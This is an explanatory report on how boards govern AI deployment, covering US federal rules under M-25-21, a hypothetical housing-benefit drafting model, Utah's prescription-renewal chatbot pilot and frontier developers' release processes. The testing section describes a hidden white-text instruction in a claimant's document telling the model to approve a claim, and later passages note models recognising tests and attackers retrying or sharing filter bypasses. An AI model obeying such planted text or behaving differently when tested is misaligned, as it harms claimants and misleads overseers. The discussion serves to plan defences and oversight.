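The board has less power than its membership suggests. Under the memorandum, it must "coordinate and govern" AI issues across the agency, but other people make most decisions about individual systems.

| Question | Who deals with it under M-25-21 |
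|---|---|
| How should the agency coordinate its use of AI? | The governance board |
| Is this use high-impact? | An agency official, but the chief AI officer can revisit the answer |
| Does the impact assessment have gaps? | An independent reviewer, who comments |
| Are the remaining risks acceptable? | A named official, who signs the risk acceptance |
| Can the system skip a required safeguard? | The chief AI officer, who can grant a waiver |
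| Can a small pilot start without the full safeguards? | The chief AI officer, who certifies it |

The independent reviewer works for the agency but must not have helped to develop the system. The official who accepts the risk must receive the reviewer's comments, but doesn't have to act on or answer them. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) reports that under the Biden-era memorandum, the chief AI officer or an advisory board did this review. Now any uninvolved colleague can do it. That colleague may know the subject better than the chief AI officer, but may be too junior to criticise a project that the agency's leaders want.

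Vought encourages agencies to let the official responsible for a system's results accept its risks. At the housing agency, that would be the head of claims. This makes some sense, because they know how delays affect claimants and can't blame a distant committee if the tool fails. But the head of claims also gets credit when the backlog shrinks, while the people whose claims the agency wrongly refuses bear most of the harm. The board could correct for this by seeing every risk acceptance before anyone signs it, though the memorandum doesn't require that.

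### Who can waive a safeguard?

The chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system after concluding in writing that following the safeguard would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must consult other relevant officials but can't delegate the decision. Each waiver needs a new certification every year. The officer must report each waiver to the White House budget office (OMB) within 30 days, and the agency must normally publish a summary.

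Langevin considers this standard more permissive than the previous one. However, FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* quotes the same two grounds in its account of the Biden-era policy, so the test doesn't seem to have changed. The chief AI officers who apply it, though, now have a different job. MeriTalk quotes an April 2025 fact sheet saying that they should be "change agents and AI advocates", so officials whose job is to promote AI decide when a safeguard is too much of an obstacle.

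FedScoop found that in 2025 the chief AI officers of the homeland security and housing departments were also their chief information officers. Such an officer might be asked to waive a test for a system that their own staff had installed. The best argument for letting one person decide is that they can't shift responsibility to a committee, but this holds only if people can see the decisions. Most of the 20 compliance plans FedScoop found in 2025 described a process for waivers, but none reported that the agency had granted one.

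The Department of Homeland Security has gone further by letting its chief AI officer waive any requirement of a directive that took effect in September 2026, even its list of prohibited uses (Wilkinson, 2026, *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*). One prohibition covers improper large-scale surveillance and predictions of people's future behaviour. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the officer can issue waivers without an outside check by privacy or civil rights staff and without telling Congress or the public, and that waivers never have to expire.

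A waiver must still be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so the annual certification and the report to OMB should still apply to waivers of the safeguards in M-25-21. Neither requirement protects the department's own prohibitions where they go beyond the memorandum, and its critics are most worried about those rules. A department may need some way to make exceptions in an emergency, but it could require a second signature from the privacy or civil rights office and let each waiver lapse after, say, 90 days.

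OMB does not appear to have amended M-25-21 since issuing it in April 2025. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) is a separate memorandum about contracts for language models.

Agencies can give their boards more power than the memorandum requires. The General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, has done so, according to its *Artificial intelligence compliance plan* (2025). Its board is a "decisional body" with a chair, a co-chair and 20 other seats for senior officials, including the heads of privacy, civil rights and information security. Below it, a working group called the AI Safety Team assesses risks and reviews proposed uses. Requests for waivers go to the board as well as to the chief AI officer, according to Langevin. The Department of Transportation has a separate committee on safety,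 rights and security, which advises the chief AI officer and reports its findings to the governance board, so the board also hears about a system from people who aren't trying to get it approved.

### A hospital, a company and a national committee

Duke Health, a hospital system in North Carolina, set up a committee for clinical algorithms in 2021. Duke's chief health information officer, a doctor, has led it with a senior data scientist from the medical school. Bedoya and colleagues described the committee in 2022, when it mainly dealt with prediction models rather than generated text. A model has to pass the committee's checks before moving from one stage to the next. At one stage, it runs on current patients without clinicians seeing the results. The committee can therefore hold a model back before it affects anyone's care.

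*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) reports that Microsoft's AETHER Committee advises the company's leaders on AI and had 20 members. Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI handles individual cases. Employees must report planned uses that could affect someone's legal position or life opportunities, cause physical or psychological injury, or threaten human rights, and the office can then set conditions. Both bodies are part of Microsoft, so senior management can overrule or reorganise them. Sony's ethics committee, which *Responsible AI Pattern Catalogue* (2022) mentions, reviews proposals and gives the project team feedback and guidance.

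Australia's federal government announced an AI Review Committee in June 2026. It advises agencies on new uses that still carry a high risk after safeguards, and on those an agency considers highly sensitive, complex or novel. It can also review serious incidents once the agency has dealt with them. Digital Transformation Agency (2026) lists six members, all government officials. The Digital Transformation Agency's head chairs the committee, and the others include the privacy commissioner, the national cyber security coordinator and the tax office's chief data officer.

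The committee's advice is not binding. The Digital Transformation Agency's *About the AI Review Committee* states that agencies remain responsible for identifying and managing their own risks. An agency that underestimates a risk may therefore never refer the system to the committee. The terms of reference in WA Government's *AI Advisory Board* (2025) partly address this problem by requiring members of Western Australia's state board to look for projects that agencies should have submitted but didn't.

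Duke's committee can hold a tool back, while Australia's can only advise. This may be partly because Duke's committee works inside the organisation that will use the tool, while the six members of Australia's advise many agencies whose work they can't know in detail.

### Should a board have a veto?

Schuett and colleagues wrote for companies that develop advanced AI, but most of the design choices they discuss also arise in a hospital or a benefits office. They expect boards with binding powers to be more effective and credible. If the housing agency's board can only advise, the head of claims can launch the tool despite the board's concerns. The agency might then tell the public that an expert board reviewed the system, without mentioning that the board advised against it.

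There are also good arguments for giving a board only an advisory role. A veto blurs responsibility, because managers can treat approval as proof that the system is safe. Schuett and colleagues warn that other teams may assess risks less thoroughly if they rely on the board to do it. Staff may also be more open about a system's faults with an adviser than with a committee that can cancel their project. A board can also wrongly veto a tool that would have helped claimants.

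It is also hard to make a board's decisions legally binding. An organisation can agree to this in a contract with a separate board, but the worst legal consequence of ignoring a decision is liability for breach of contract. In 2023, Schuett and colleagues knew of only one ethics board whose decisions were binding in practice, Meta's Oversight Board. It can reverse Meta's decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, a much narrower power than deciding whether the company may launch a product.

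Advisers can still make their advice harder to ignore by publishing it or resigning. In 2022, Axon, which makes Tasers, announced plans for Taser-equipped drones in schools without first consulting its ethics board, and nine of the board's 11 members publicly resigned. But advisers can resign only once, and a company that cares less about its reputation can let them leave.

For high-impact uses, a sensible compromise would let the board block a launch and let only the head of the organisation overrule it, in writing and with published reasons. The rules should also rule out other ways around the board. For example, its veto would have little effect if the chief AI officer could waive a safeguard the board had required.

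Under Western Australia's draft terms, the board's decisions "are not binding and cannot prevent the progress of an AI project", though the board could refer a project to a more senior council (WA Government, 2024). Because the terms are explicit about this limit, staff and the public can see that the board's review is not an approval.

### Insiders, outsiders and the power to remove them

Board members who work for the organisation know whom to ask and can tell when a report leaves something out, but they may have to criticise a project that their own boss supports. Outside members risk less by objecting, but they depend on what the organisation chooses to show them. It can withhold a bad test result or bury it in a 300-page file. Schuett and colleagues recommend that boards use several sources of information, including internal auditors and trusted employees.

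Australia's six members all work in government, but most come from outside the agency whose system they review. The privacy commissioner is quite independent, but her office also enforces privacy law, so she might later have to investigate a system she had advised on. According to NSW Government's *AI Review Committee*, the state committee in New South Wales is chaired by an outsider, Ed Santow, a professor and former human rights commissioner.

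A poor choice of members can force a board to close before it starts work. In 2019, Google announced an eight-member advisory council on AI and closed it a week later, after employees petitioned against some of the people it had appointed. Schuett and colleagues therefore suggest that a special committee choose the first members, and that the board then choose their successors. This keeps management from gradually filling the board with allies. But members could keep appointing people who think like them, so it seems better for an outside body to fill at least some seats.

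The rules for removing members matter even more, because a member who can be removed over one unwelcome vote isn't independent. Schuett and colleagues would require a special majority and a serious reason, such as breaking the code of conduct, and would never allow members to be removed for their decisions.

Federal boards work differently because members hold their seats through their jobs. An agency can't leave its privacy or civil rights officials off the board, but it can replace them or narrow their jobs. The chief privacy officer at the Department of Homeland Security used to have to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections. Wilkinson reports that the officer now only has to ensure that it "complies" with them.

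A board's funding can also weaken its independence. Meta funds its Oversight Board several years in advance through a trust, and the board's annual budget is $20 million. The Australian Department of Finance lists A$7.7 million over four years for the Digital Transformation Agency's governance work on AI, which includes the review committee. That is less than A$2 million a year, so the committee will probably rely heavily on what agencies tell it.

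### Votes, quorum and dissent

M-25-21 sets no rules on voting, quorum or dissent, so each agency has to write its own.

Suppose the housing agency's board has nine members. Its *quorum*, the number who must attend for a decision to count, is five, and a majority of those present decides. If only five attend, three people can approve a system. They could be the head of claims who wants the tool, the head of IT who bought it, and a finance director who expects it to save money.

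A higher quorum would prevent this but could stop the board from working. If each member attends 80% of meetings and absences are unrelated, at least five members will be present at 98% of meetings, but at least eight will be present at only 44%. Schuett and colleagues point out that a high threshold biases a board towards inaction. Whether inaction protects anyone depends on the default, because a cancelled meeting delays a system that needs the board's approval but lets through one that launches unless the board objects.

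Specifying who must attend may help more. The agency could keep a quorum of five but require the privacy or civil rights member and someone who knows the work to attend whenever the board discusses a high-impact use. Each should have a deputy, so that nobody can block a decision by staying away.

The *product owner*, here the head of claims, should attend but not vote. The board needs to hear from the person who knows how the tool works and will have to carry out the board's conditions. But that person has too direct an interest in the launch to vote, and three votes are enough to approve a system. These reasons outweigh the argument that managers may comply more willingly with a decision they helped to make. Schuett and colleagues also say that members with a conflict of interest must abstain. People who report to the product owner shouldn't vote either, since they aren't free to vote against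 their manager.

Dissent is worth recording because the official who signs the risk acceptance otherwise can't tell a 5–4 vote from a unanimous one. If a member voted no because the tests included few claimants with irregular hours, the official and the auditors who later look for errors need to know. The argument against recording dissent is that members may speak less freely, or save their best points for the minutes. Western Australia's board keeps members' opinions confidential unless otherwise stated. The housing agency could record the reasons for a dissent without the member's name and pass them on with the independent reviewer's comments.

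The board also needs the power to call its own meetings, since a tool can start to fail between scheduled ones. Axon's board had only two official meetings a year, with informal contact in between.

### People who know the work, and people who live with the decisions

M-25-21 always requires certain board members, most of whom are there for their knowledge of technology, money or law. People who will use an AI system join only when relevant, and those whose cases it will decide have no seat. Agencies must, where appropriate, give users and the public a way to submit feedback. The memorandum also recommends consulting them, for example by holding hearings or watching people use the system.

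Langevin argues that governance boards need people who understand both the technology and the agency's mission. One of her examples is REACH VET, a Department of Veterans Affairs program that predicts which veterans have a higher risk of suicide so that clinicians can contact them. A statistician can test whether the program misses some groups more often than others. A clinician knows whether anyone has time to make the calls. A veteran can tell the board what it's like to get an unexpected call, and whether some people would stop confiding in their doctors if they knew a model was analyzing the notes.

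The housing agency's board knew that 5% of the drafts were wrong, but not which cases to worry about. An experienced caseworker could have warned the board that a single late letter from an employer often decides a claim, and asked how many test cases included one. The board also waived the translated appeal form, which its members probably saw as a missing document. A claimant who reads little English would have recognised that the form was the only way to get a wrong refusal corrected.

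Deciding who should speak for claimants is harder. One tenant can't represent everyone who applies for housing benefit, and may feel outnumbered by eight officials with technical papers. Someone from a tenants' advice service sees many more cases, but may mostly meet people who already know how to complain. It would make sense to have one of each, brief them before the meeting, and provide someone independent to explain the test results.

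Board members should be paid. Axon gave its board members $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each meeting they attended. A housing agency could pay far less, but if it pays nothing and the board meets on weekday mornings, claimants with hourly jobs will lose wages by attending.

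## What does a board check before it approves a deployment?

A tenant or caseworker on the housing agency's board can ask good questions about the drafting model only if someone has tested it and recorded the results. Most of this work happens before the board meets.

The head of claims first submits an intake form describing what the model will draft, whose claims it will affect, what data it will read and how a wrong letter could harm a claimant. The chief AI officer's staff use the form to decide how much review the tool needs. A tool that tidies up meeting notes can go ahead under the agency's general rules, but one that drafts refusals of housing benefit is a high-impact use, so it needs full testing and a decision by the board.

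Proposals can outnumber the people qualified to assess them. In its slides for the medical licensing board, the State of Utah asked for help with about 40 new pilot proposals. Vought advises federal agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. A model that drafts demands for repayment wouldn't qualify for streamlined approval just because it runs on the same software as one that drafts awards, since its mistakes do a different kind of harm.

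### Testing a model the agency can't inspect

The housing agency buys its model from a vendor that won't share the code or the training data. M-25-21 still requires the agency to test the system before deployment. For example, Vought writes, the agency can send the model queries and look at the outputs, or give the vendor test cases and get the results back.

An agency is safer running the test itself, because a vendor that has seen the test cases can adjust the model to do well on them, perhaps without meaning to cheat. Vought encourages agencies to check that vendors haven't trained their systems on the test data. The simplest protection is to use cases the vendor has never seen and bar the vendor by contract from keeping them.

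The agency can run the model on the documents from 400 old claims in its archive and compare each draft with the caseworker's decision at the time. Caseworkers make mistakes too, so when the two disagree, an experienced colleague should settle the case without knowing which answer came from the model. The colleague should also recheck some cases where they agreed, since both may have made the same mistake.

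The agency should run each case several times, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. If the model awards a claim in four runs out of five and refuses it in the fifth, a single run will usually miss the problem.

### Inventions, omissions and hidden instructions

Invented facts are the easiest errors to test for. Ordinary software can look up every amount, date and rule in the draft, and a person can check whatever doesn't match the file. The Generative AI Profile, a voluntary guide published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), recommends verifying sources and citations before and after deployment.

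Testers can check for omissions by running a claim twice, once with the employer's letter about reduced hours and once without it. The letter changes the right answer, so if the decision is the same both times, the model did not use the letter. They can then move the letter to the end of the file, or replace it with a poor scan, to see when the model starts to miss it.

A similar test can reveal unfair treatment. Testers change something that should make no difference, such as the claimant's name or the language of the application, and check whether the decision stays the same. This won't find every difference between groups, because some claimants also have different kinds of evidence, such as foreign payslips. The agency therefore needs a separate error rate for those claimants.

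Measuring the error rate for one group of claims takes more cases than a board might expect. Suppose 40 of the 400 test claims include foreign documents and the model gets four of them wrong. The measured error rate is 10%, but the 95% interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit the result, runs from 4% to 23%. The agency couldn't tell whether the error rate for these claims is higher than the 5% average. If it tested 400 claims with foreign documents and found the same 10%, the interval would shrink to about 7% to 13%.

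Hostile inputs need a different approach. A language model receives both its instructions and the claimant's documents as text, and can mistake text in a document for an instruction. Someone could hide a line in white type on a white page telling the model to approve the claim. A *red team*, a group that attacks a system to find its weaknesses, can try such tricks before a fraudster does.

An outside red team found potential vulnerabilities in Doctronic's chatbot, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot. The office judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely. That is fairly reassuring for patients, because most have no reason to trick the chatbot into renewing the wrong drug. It would be less reassuring for a benefits agency, because people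 could get money by tricking its chatbot, and a trick that worked could spread quickly.

When the vendor updates the model, the agency should run the same cases on both versions and compare the results case by case. Each version might get 20 of 400 cases wrong, but 14 of the new version's errors might be in cases the old version got right. The error rate would be the same, but reviewers who have learned to look for missing letters may now have to catch arithmetic mistakes. The board should see which cases only the new version got wrong, as well as the total number of errors.

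### How much a clean test proves

Some errors are too serious to tolerate even at a low rate, such as a letter that reveals a claimant's new address to a violent former partner. Suppose testers find no error of this kind in 300 drafts. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent drafts is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper limit for the true rate:

*p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n*

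If an agency finds no serious errors in 300 drafts, the true rate of serious errors could plausibly be as high as about 1%. At 600 letters a day, that could mean six letters with serious errors every day. The agency would need to check about 3,000 drafts without finding a serious error to lower that limit to 0.1%.

The formula assumes that the testers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the limit doubles to 2%. The formula also assumes that the test cases resemble future claims, and 300 simple claims prove little about complicated ones. The NIST profile warns against judging a system's abilities from narrow or anecdotal tests.

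### Testing the reviewers

The board is approving both a model and the people who check its drafts, so it should test both. Vought's memorandum requires pre-deployment testing to reflect "expected real-world outcomes", and the outcome for a claimant is the letter sent after review. It also requires agencies to train and assess the people who operate high-impact systems. But it doesn't mention the share of the model's errors that reviewers catch, so an agency could probably comply by testing the model alone and giving its staff a course and a quiz.

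NIST's profile goes further and lists *human-AI configuration*, the way people and a system work together, among 12 kinds of risk, with automation bias and over-reliance as examples. It suggests testing people's proficiency separately from the model's abilities, involving operators in testing, and tracking how well people and the system perform together over time. It sets no sample sizes or pass marks, so the board has to choose them.

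The housing agency could give its reviewers 800 drafts from old claims, with errors planted in 40 of them. That keeps the error rate at the expected 5% and takes about a day and a third of normal review work. If the reviewers catch 20 of the 40 errors, the catch rate is 50%, with a 95% interval of roughly 35% to 65%. On a day with 30 wrong drafts, about 10 to 20 would go out.

The other 760 drafts are correct, so they show how often reviewers introduce mistakes. If reviewers wrongly change 15 of them, the rate is 2%, with an interval of about 1.2% to 3.2%, or 7 to 18 spoiled letters a day. The agency could save time by hiding the 40 errors among only 80 drafts, but the measured catch rate would probably be too high because errors would be so common. The 40 correct drafts would also be too few to measure how often reviewers make mistaken corrections.

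The types of errors the reviewers caught also matter. Suppose the test included 20 wrong figures and 20 omissions, and the reviewers caught 15 of the wrong figures but only 5 of the omissions, or 50% overall. If most of the model's real errors are omissions, the catch rate in daily work will be below 50%, and it will be close to 25% if nearly all of them are.

Forty seeded errors give a wide interval, 35% to 65%, but they are enough to show that staff don't catch nearly everything. A board may well assume they do if it hears only that "staff review every letter." The agency would need about 160 seeded errors to halve the interval. The result may overstate how well reviewers perform, because they know they are taking part in a test. They should at least work under the time limits they will have after the launch.

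### The seven parts of an impact assessment

The results go into the impact assessment. Vought requires federal agencies to cover seven subjects in it, and the housing agency could use the same list.

| Part | What M-25-21 requires | What the housing agency could report |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose and benefit | Expected benefits, compared with the existing process | Wrong letters and waiting times, with and without the model |
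| Data and model quality | A summary of the data behind the system and its fitness for the purpose | What the vendor disclosed, and the agency's own test results |
| Impacts on rights | Effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with planned safeguards | Error rates for claimants with foreign documents, and the missing translated appeal form |
| Reassessment | A schedule, and procedures for significant changes | Dates, and the events that would bring the model back to the board |
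| Costs | Direct costs and expected savings | The vendor's fee, and 100 to 300 staff hours of review a day |
| Independent review | Comments from someone in the agency who did not help develop the system | Gaps in the tests |
| Risk acceptance | The signature of the person accepting the risk | A named official's signature |

The first part depends on knowing how well caseworkers do without the model. If reviewers catch 50% of errors and wrongly change 2% of correct drafts, the agency would send about 26 wrong letters a day, 15 with errors that reviewers missed and 11 with errors they introduced. That is fewer than caseworkers would send without the model if their error rate were 8%, but more than if it were 3%.

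The second part is likely to be the weakest, because vendors often reveal little about their training data. The agency's own tests are more useful because they show how the model handles housing claims.

For the third part, an agency must also consider the effects of not using AI. This is fair because a family that waits three months for a decision may fall behind on the rent even if the decision is right. But the assessment should compare the model with both doing nothing and other ways to shorten the wait, such as hiring caseworkers.

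An agency could fill in all seven parts and still learn very little, because M-25-21 sets no minimum result for any of them. The board should therefore set its own pass marks before the tests begin. After months of work on a tool, people will find reasons to accept a catch rate of 50%, but that is harder if the board has already set a minimum of 70% in writing.

### Approve, pilot or refuse

A board can approve a proposal unchanged, but that mostly suits low-risk tools. It would more likely attach conditions to the drafting model, and these are useful only if someone can check whether staff meet them. For example, an auditor can check that reviewers spend at least ten minutes on each refusal, but not that they "exercise appropriate care".

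If the tests leave important questions open, the board can order a pilot. The agency could start with a silent run, as Duke Health does. The model would draft letters that nobody sends, while caseworkers decide the same claims as usual. A later pilot with real letters would also show whether claimants understand them.

Vought requires agencies, when possible, to let people opt in and out of federal pilots that skip some of the usual safeguards, with enough notice to make an informed choice. A claimant whose rent is due has a real choice only if opting out doesn't mean a longer wait.

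The board should refuse a proposal unless someone can show that the reviewed system does better than the current process. It can also approve only part of a proposal, for example by letting the model draft awards but leaving refusals to caseworkers. Approval is never final, because under M-25-21 agencies must stop using a high-impact system if they can't properly reduce its risks.

### Utah's first 250 patients

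Utah's pilot with Doctronic is a *staged release*, which gives a system more freedom as evidence of its safety builds up. Medical Economics (2026) reported that physicians had to review the first 250 renewals in each drug class. The agreement the state and the company signed in October 2025 is less demanding. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the first phase covers 250 patients overall, the second covers the next 1,000, and in the third, physicians sample 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

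The agreement covers more than 190 drugs in nine classes, from eye drops to blood thinners. If "drug class" means these nine groups, the reported version would have required 2,250 reviews in advance. The signed version would average about 28 patients per class. Even if reviewers found no serious errors among 28 patients, the true rate of serious errors in that class could still be about 10%. A mistake with a blood thinner can also do far more harm than one with an allergy pill.

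If the first 250 patients had no serious errors, the upper limit on the serious error rate for all the drugs together would be 1.2%, as noted earlier. If the 1,000 patients in the second phase also had none, the limit would fall to about 0.24%. But if the true rate were 1%, about ten of those 1,000 patients would get a seriously wrong renewal before a physician looked at it.

Problems take a long time to detect in the third phase. Suppose the chatbot handles 2,000 renewals a month and makes a serious error in 0.5% of them, or ten a month. A 5% sample would miss all ten errors in about 60% of months.

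In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the chatbot recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed these cases and usually thought the extra information was unnecessary. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two physicians considered the renewal appropriate.

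The 97% figure favors the chatbot because a second physician reviewed only the cases the first had questioned. If second physicians had also reviewed the approved renewals and questioned 9% of them, both physicians would have accepted only about 83% of recommendations. The other 17% wouldn't necessarily be dangerous, since careful doctors often disagree about whether to order another test. The State of Utah similarly reports in its slides that physicians agreed with the chatbot as often as with each other.

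A more serious weakness is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the chatbot had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent fainting spell, both physicians would approve the renewal without knowing about it. The patient's medical record might show what the chatbot missed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to make access to that record a condition of the pilot, and the state's slides list better requirements for health records among the changes the state has made.

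The doctors who supplied these figures also work with Doctronic, although the state has since started an independent review. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, so readers can't calculate a confidence interval for the 91%. On its status page, the state reported no serious safety incidents in the first three months and rated the disagreements it had received as minor to moderate. The state had no solid evidence of benefits yet because it planned to measure most of them later.

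The agreement names the measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the chatbot, but not the scores it must reach. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) says the system must show "consistent safety" before the second phase, which also leaves the standard to officials' judgement. They can keep the pilot in its first phase for longer than 250 patients if something worries them, but they can also move on after a mediocre result.

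The sample sizes may not come from a calculation of acceptable risk. The Utah Department of Commerce uses the same numbers, 250 and 1,000, for another pilot with Legion Health, in which a chatbot renews psychiatric medication and must screen for signs of mania or suicidal thoughts. The two pilots have different risks, so it would be a coincidence if the same sample sizes suited both.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026), which saw the terms too late to influence them, objected in April that officials had gone ahead without consulting it. Eleven of its 14 members called for an immediate suspension. The officials replied that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that it included many of their suggestions. They refused to suspend it because a physician was still checking every renewal. That was a reasonable answer for the first phase, but it won't apply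 in the second, when a physician will no longer check every renewal.

### When the board should look again

Changing a system can make old test results less reliable. In Utah, physicians judged the chatbot overly cautious in 31% of the cases it passed on to them, and a Doctronic founder told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more. The state's policy office has said it isn't in a hurry to make the chatbot less cautious. A tuned system might well be better, but earlier physician reviews would be weaker evidence of its safety. The state should restart the 250-patient count after such a change, at least for the kinds of cases it affects.

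Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law professor on Utah's healthcare AI advisory group, fears that once an organisation has adopted a tool, vendors may make significant changes to it with less scrutiny than it got at first, according to TechTarget.

Vought requires agencies to plan for reassessment after a "significant modification", which is a change to the system or its context that makes earlier tests, training or documents misleading. Even without a software update, the old results may no longer apply if the housing agency starts using the model for disability benefits, or if a new law changes how the agency counts income. The agency should also treat a cut in review time as a significant modification, because it changes the catch rate that the board relied on.

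Vendors don't always announce updates, so the contract should require notice and, if possible, let the agency keep the old version until it has tested the new one. The agency can also run the same 50 claims through the model every week. If several decisions change at once, the agency should ask the vendor why.

Other triggers should be based on results. Suppose that each week auditors check 300 randomly chosen drafts before reviewers see them. At a 5% error rate, they would expect to find 15 errors. If the agency alerts the board whenever they find 24 or more, chance alone will cause a false alarm about once a year. If the error rate doubled, the first week's check would trigger an alert about nine times out of ten. A single very serious error, such as a revealed address, should bring the model back to the board whatever the weekly total.

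An alert is of little use if the agency can't manage without the model. Vought requires agencies to have a plan for discontinuing a high-impact system that isn't performing properly. If the housing agency has to switch the model off, it needs enough trained caseworkers to decide at least the urgent claims by hand, and it needs to know which letters to recheck.

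## How do frontier AI companies decide whether to release a model?

Before a vendor could offer the housing agency a drafting tool, the developer of the underlying model had to decide that the model was safe enough to release. Many vendors build on models from a few large developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The industry calls the most capable of these models *frontier models*.

The agency's board approves one use, so it can test the model on 400 old claims and count the drafts that are wrong. A developer can't test every use this way, because people will use the same model to draft refusals, write software, plan experiments and do many things the company hasn't anticipated. The developer therefore starts with the worst harms it can foresee, tests whether the model could help cause them, and judges whether its safeguards would prevent that.

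Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets a biological weapons threshold at models that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a weapon capable of catastrophic damage. Once a model might cross this threshold, Anthropic needs protections. Its protections include filters that block dangerous requests, controls on who can bypass the filters, and rewards for outsiders who find ways around them.

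These tests are harder to interpret than an error rate. If the model fails a dangerous task, the testers may have prompted it poorly, so they have to try as hard as an attacker would. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists among its limitations that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

People can also keep trying to get past a safeguard. If a filter blocks 99.9% of dangerous requests and the attempts are independent, someone who makes 1,000 attempts has about a 63% chance of getting at least one through. An attacker who finds a reliable way past the filter can share it.

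Anthropic's policy covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other harms to separate rules. A model could pass all of the policy's tests and still leave an employer's letter out of a housing decision, so the developer's release decision can't replace the agency's own deployment review.

### From test results to a decision

The table shows how the three companies divide the work. The entries for Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, follow the September 2025 version of its framework.

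| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests? | Staff and some outside testers | Staff and some outside evaluators | Staff and some outside testers |
| Who advises? | Safety Advisory Group | Internal critics and, usually, outside experts | Safety staff |
| Who decides? | Chief executive or a delegate | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | An internal governance body |
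| Who can overrule? | The board and its safety committee | The board | Google's senior management |
| What does the company publish? | Findings with each frontier release | A Risk Report every three to six months, and system cards for new models | Model cards and safety reports |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, last revised in April 2025, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. A model is High if it could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and Critical if it could open new ones. OpenAI promises not to deploy a High model until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. A Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

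OpenAI staff write one report on what the model can do and another on its safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, reviews both and recommends whether the model is safe enough to deploy, according to OpenAI. The Decoder reports that management makes the final decision, so in effect the chief executive accepts the risk on the advice of his own employees.

OpenAI's board can reverse that decision. Under an agreement with the attorneys general of Delaware and California over OpenAI's restructuring, the board's Safety and Security Committee has had stronger powers since October 2025 and can halt a release even if the framework would allow it. This is the clearest formal veto at any of the three companies. Zico Kolter, the computer science professor who chairs the committee, told the Associated Press soon afterwards that it could ask for delays, but would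 not say whether it had ever held back a model.

According to Coulton (2025), OpenAI announced that it was planning on the assumption that its new models could pose a high risk. If it builds the safeguards whatever the tests show, it matters less whether a model falls just above or just below a threshold. OpenAI also promised a Frontier Risk Council of outside security practitioners, but the council only advises.

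At Anthropic, the central document is the Risk Report, which experts draft and colleagues check for weaknesses. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead. They send their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group that has no financial stake in the company and elects a majority of the board. The report does not accompany each release, so Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed.

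At Anthropic, the board and the Trust must both approve a Risk Report if the decision to go ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the argument that other companies' models already pose much the same danger. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as extra oversight for special cases. The extra approval is sensible because a company under commercial pressure may accept this argument too readily. But management oversees the writing of the report, so it is the first to judge which argument the decision depends on.

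Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to demand an outside review of a Risk Report, and it must approve the reviewers. They receive the report up to a week after the board and the Trust do, and have 30 days to comment. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the board first saw the report, and even longer after the chief executive's decision. Anthropic hopes eventually to have the outside review finished before the board finishes its own.

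Anthropic must show the full report to at least 200 employees, who can object if the public version is misleading. They can report breaches of the policy anonymously, including to an executive who doesn't answer to the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *critical capability levels*, points at which a model could cause severe harm without further safeguards. Early-warning tests are meant to show when a model is approaching one of these levels. If it reaches one, staff write a *safety case*, an argument backed by evidence that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company can make the model generally available only after the "appropriate governance function" accepts the case. An earlier version of the framework gave three internal councils as examples of who might do this.

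Outsiders can learn less about who is responsible from that wording than from OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies. Publication has also lagged behind release. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before it published the first model card.

### Companies that set their own thresholds

All three companies set their own thresholds, run most of the tests and judge the results. Critics object that this lets a company move a threshold when a model gets close to it.

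OpenAI used to promise not to release any model above "medium risk", but dropped that rule in its new framework in April 2025. Fortune (2025) reported that some experts praised the framework's clearer categories, while others were concerned about the changes.

Anthropic used to promise that it would keep the risks of its own models acceptably low whatever its competitors did. Since February 2026 it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not commit to following those recommendations on its own. It argues that if careful companies stop while others continue, the least careful ones will set the pace. This could well be true, but every company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will stop.

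Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research twice in 2026. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automation seems to have doubled the pace of AI progress. For example, if a combined measure of computing power and efficiency normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the pace would mean two years' progress in one, or 81-fold growth.

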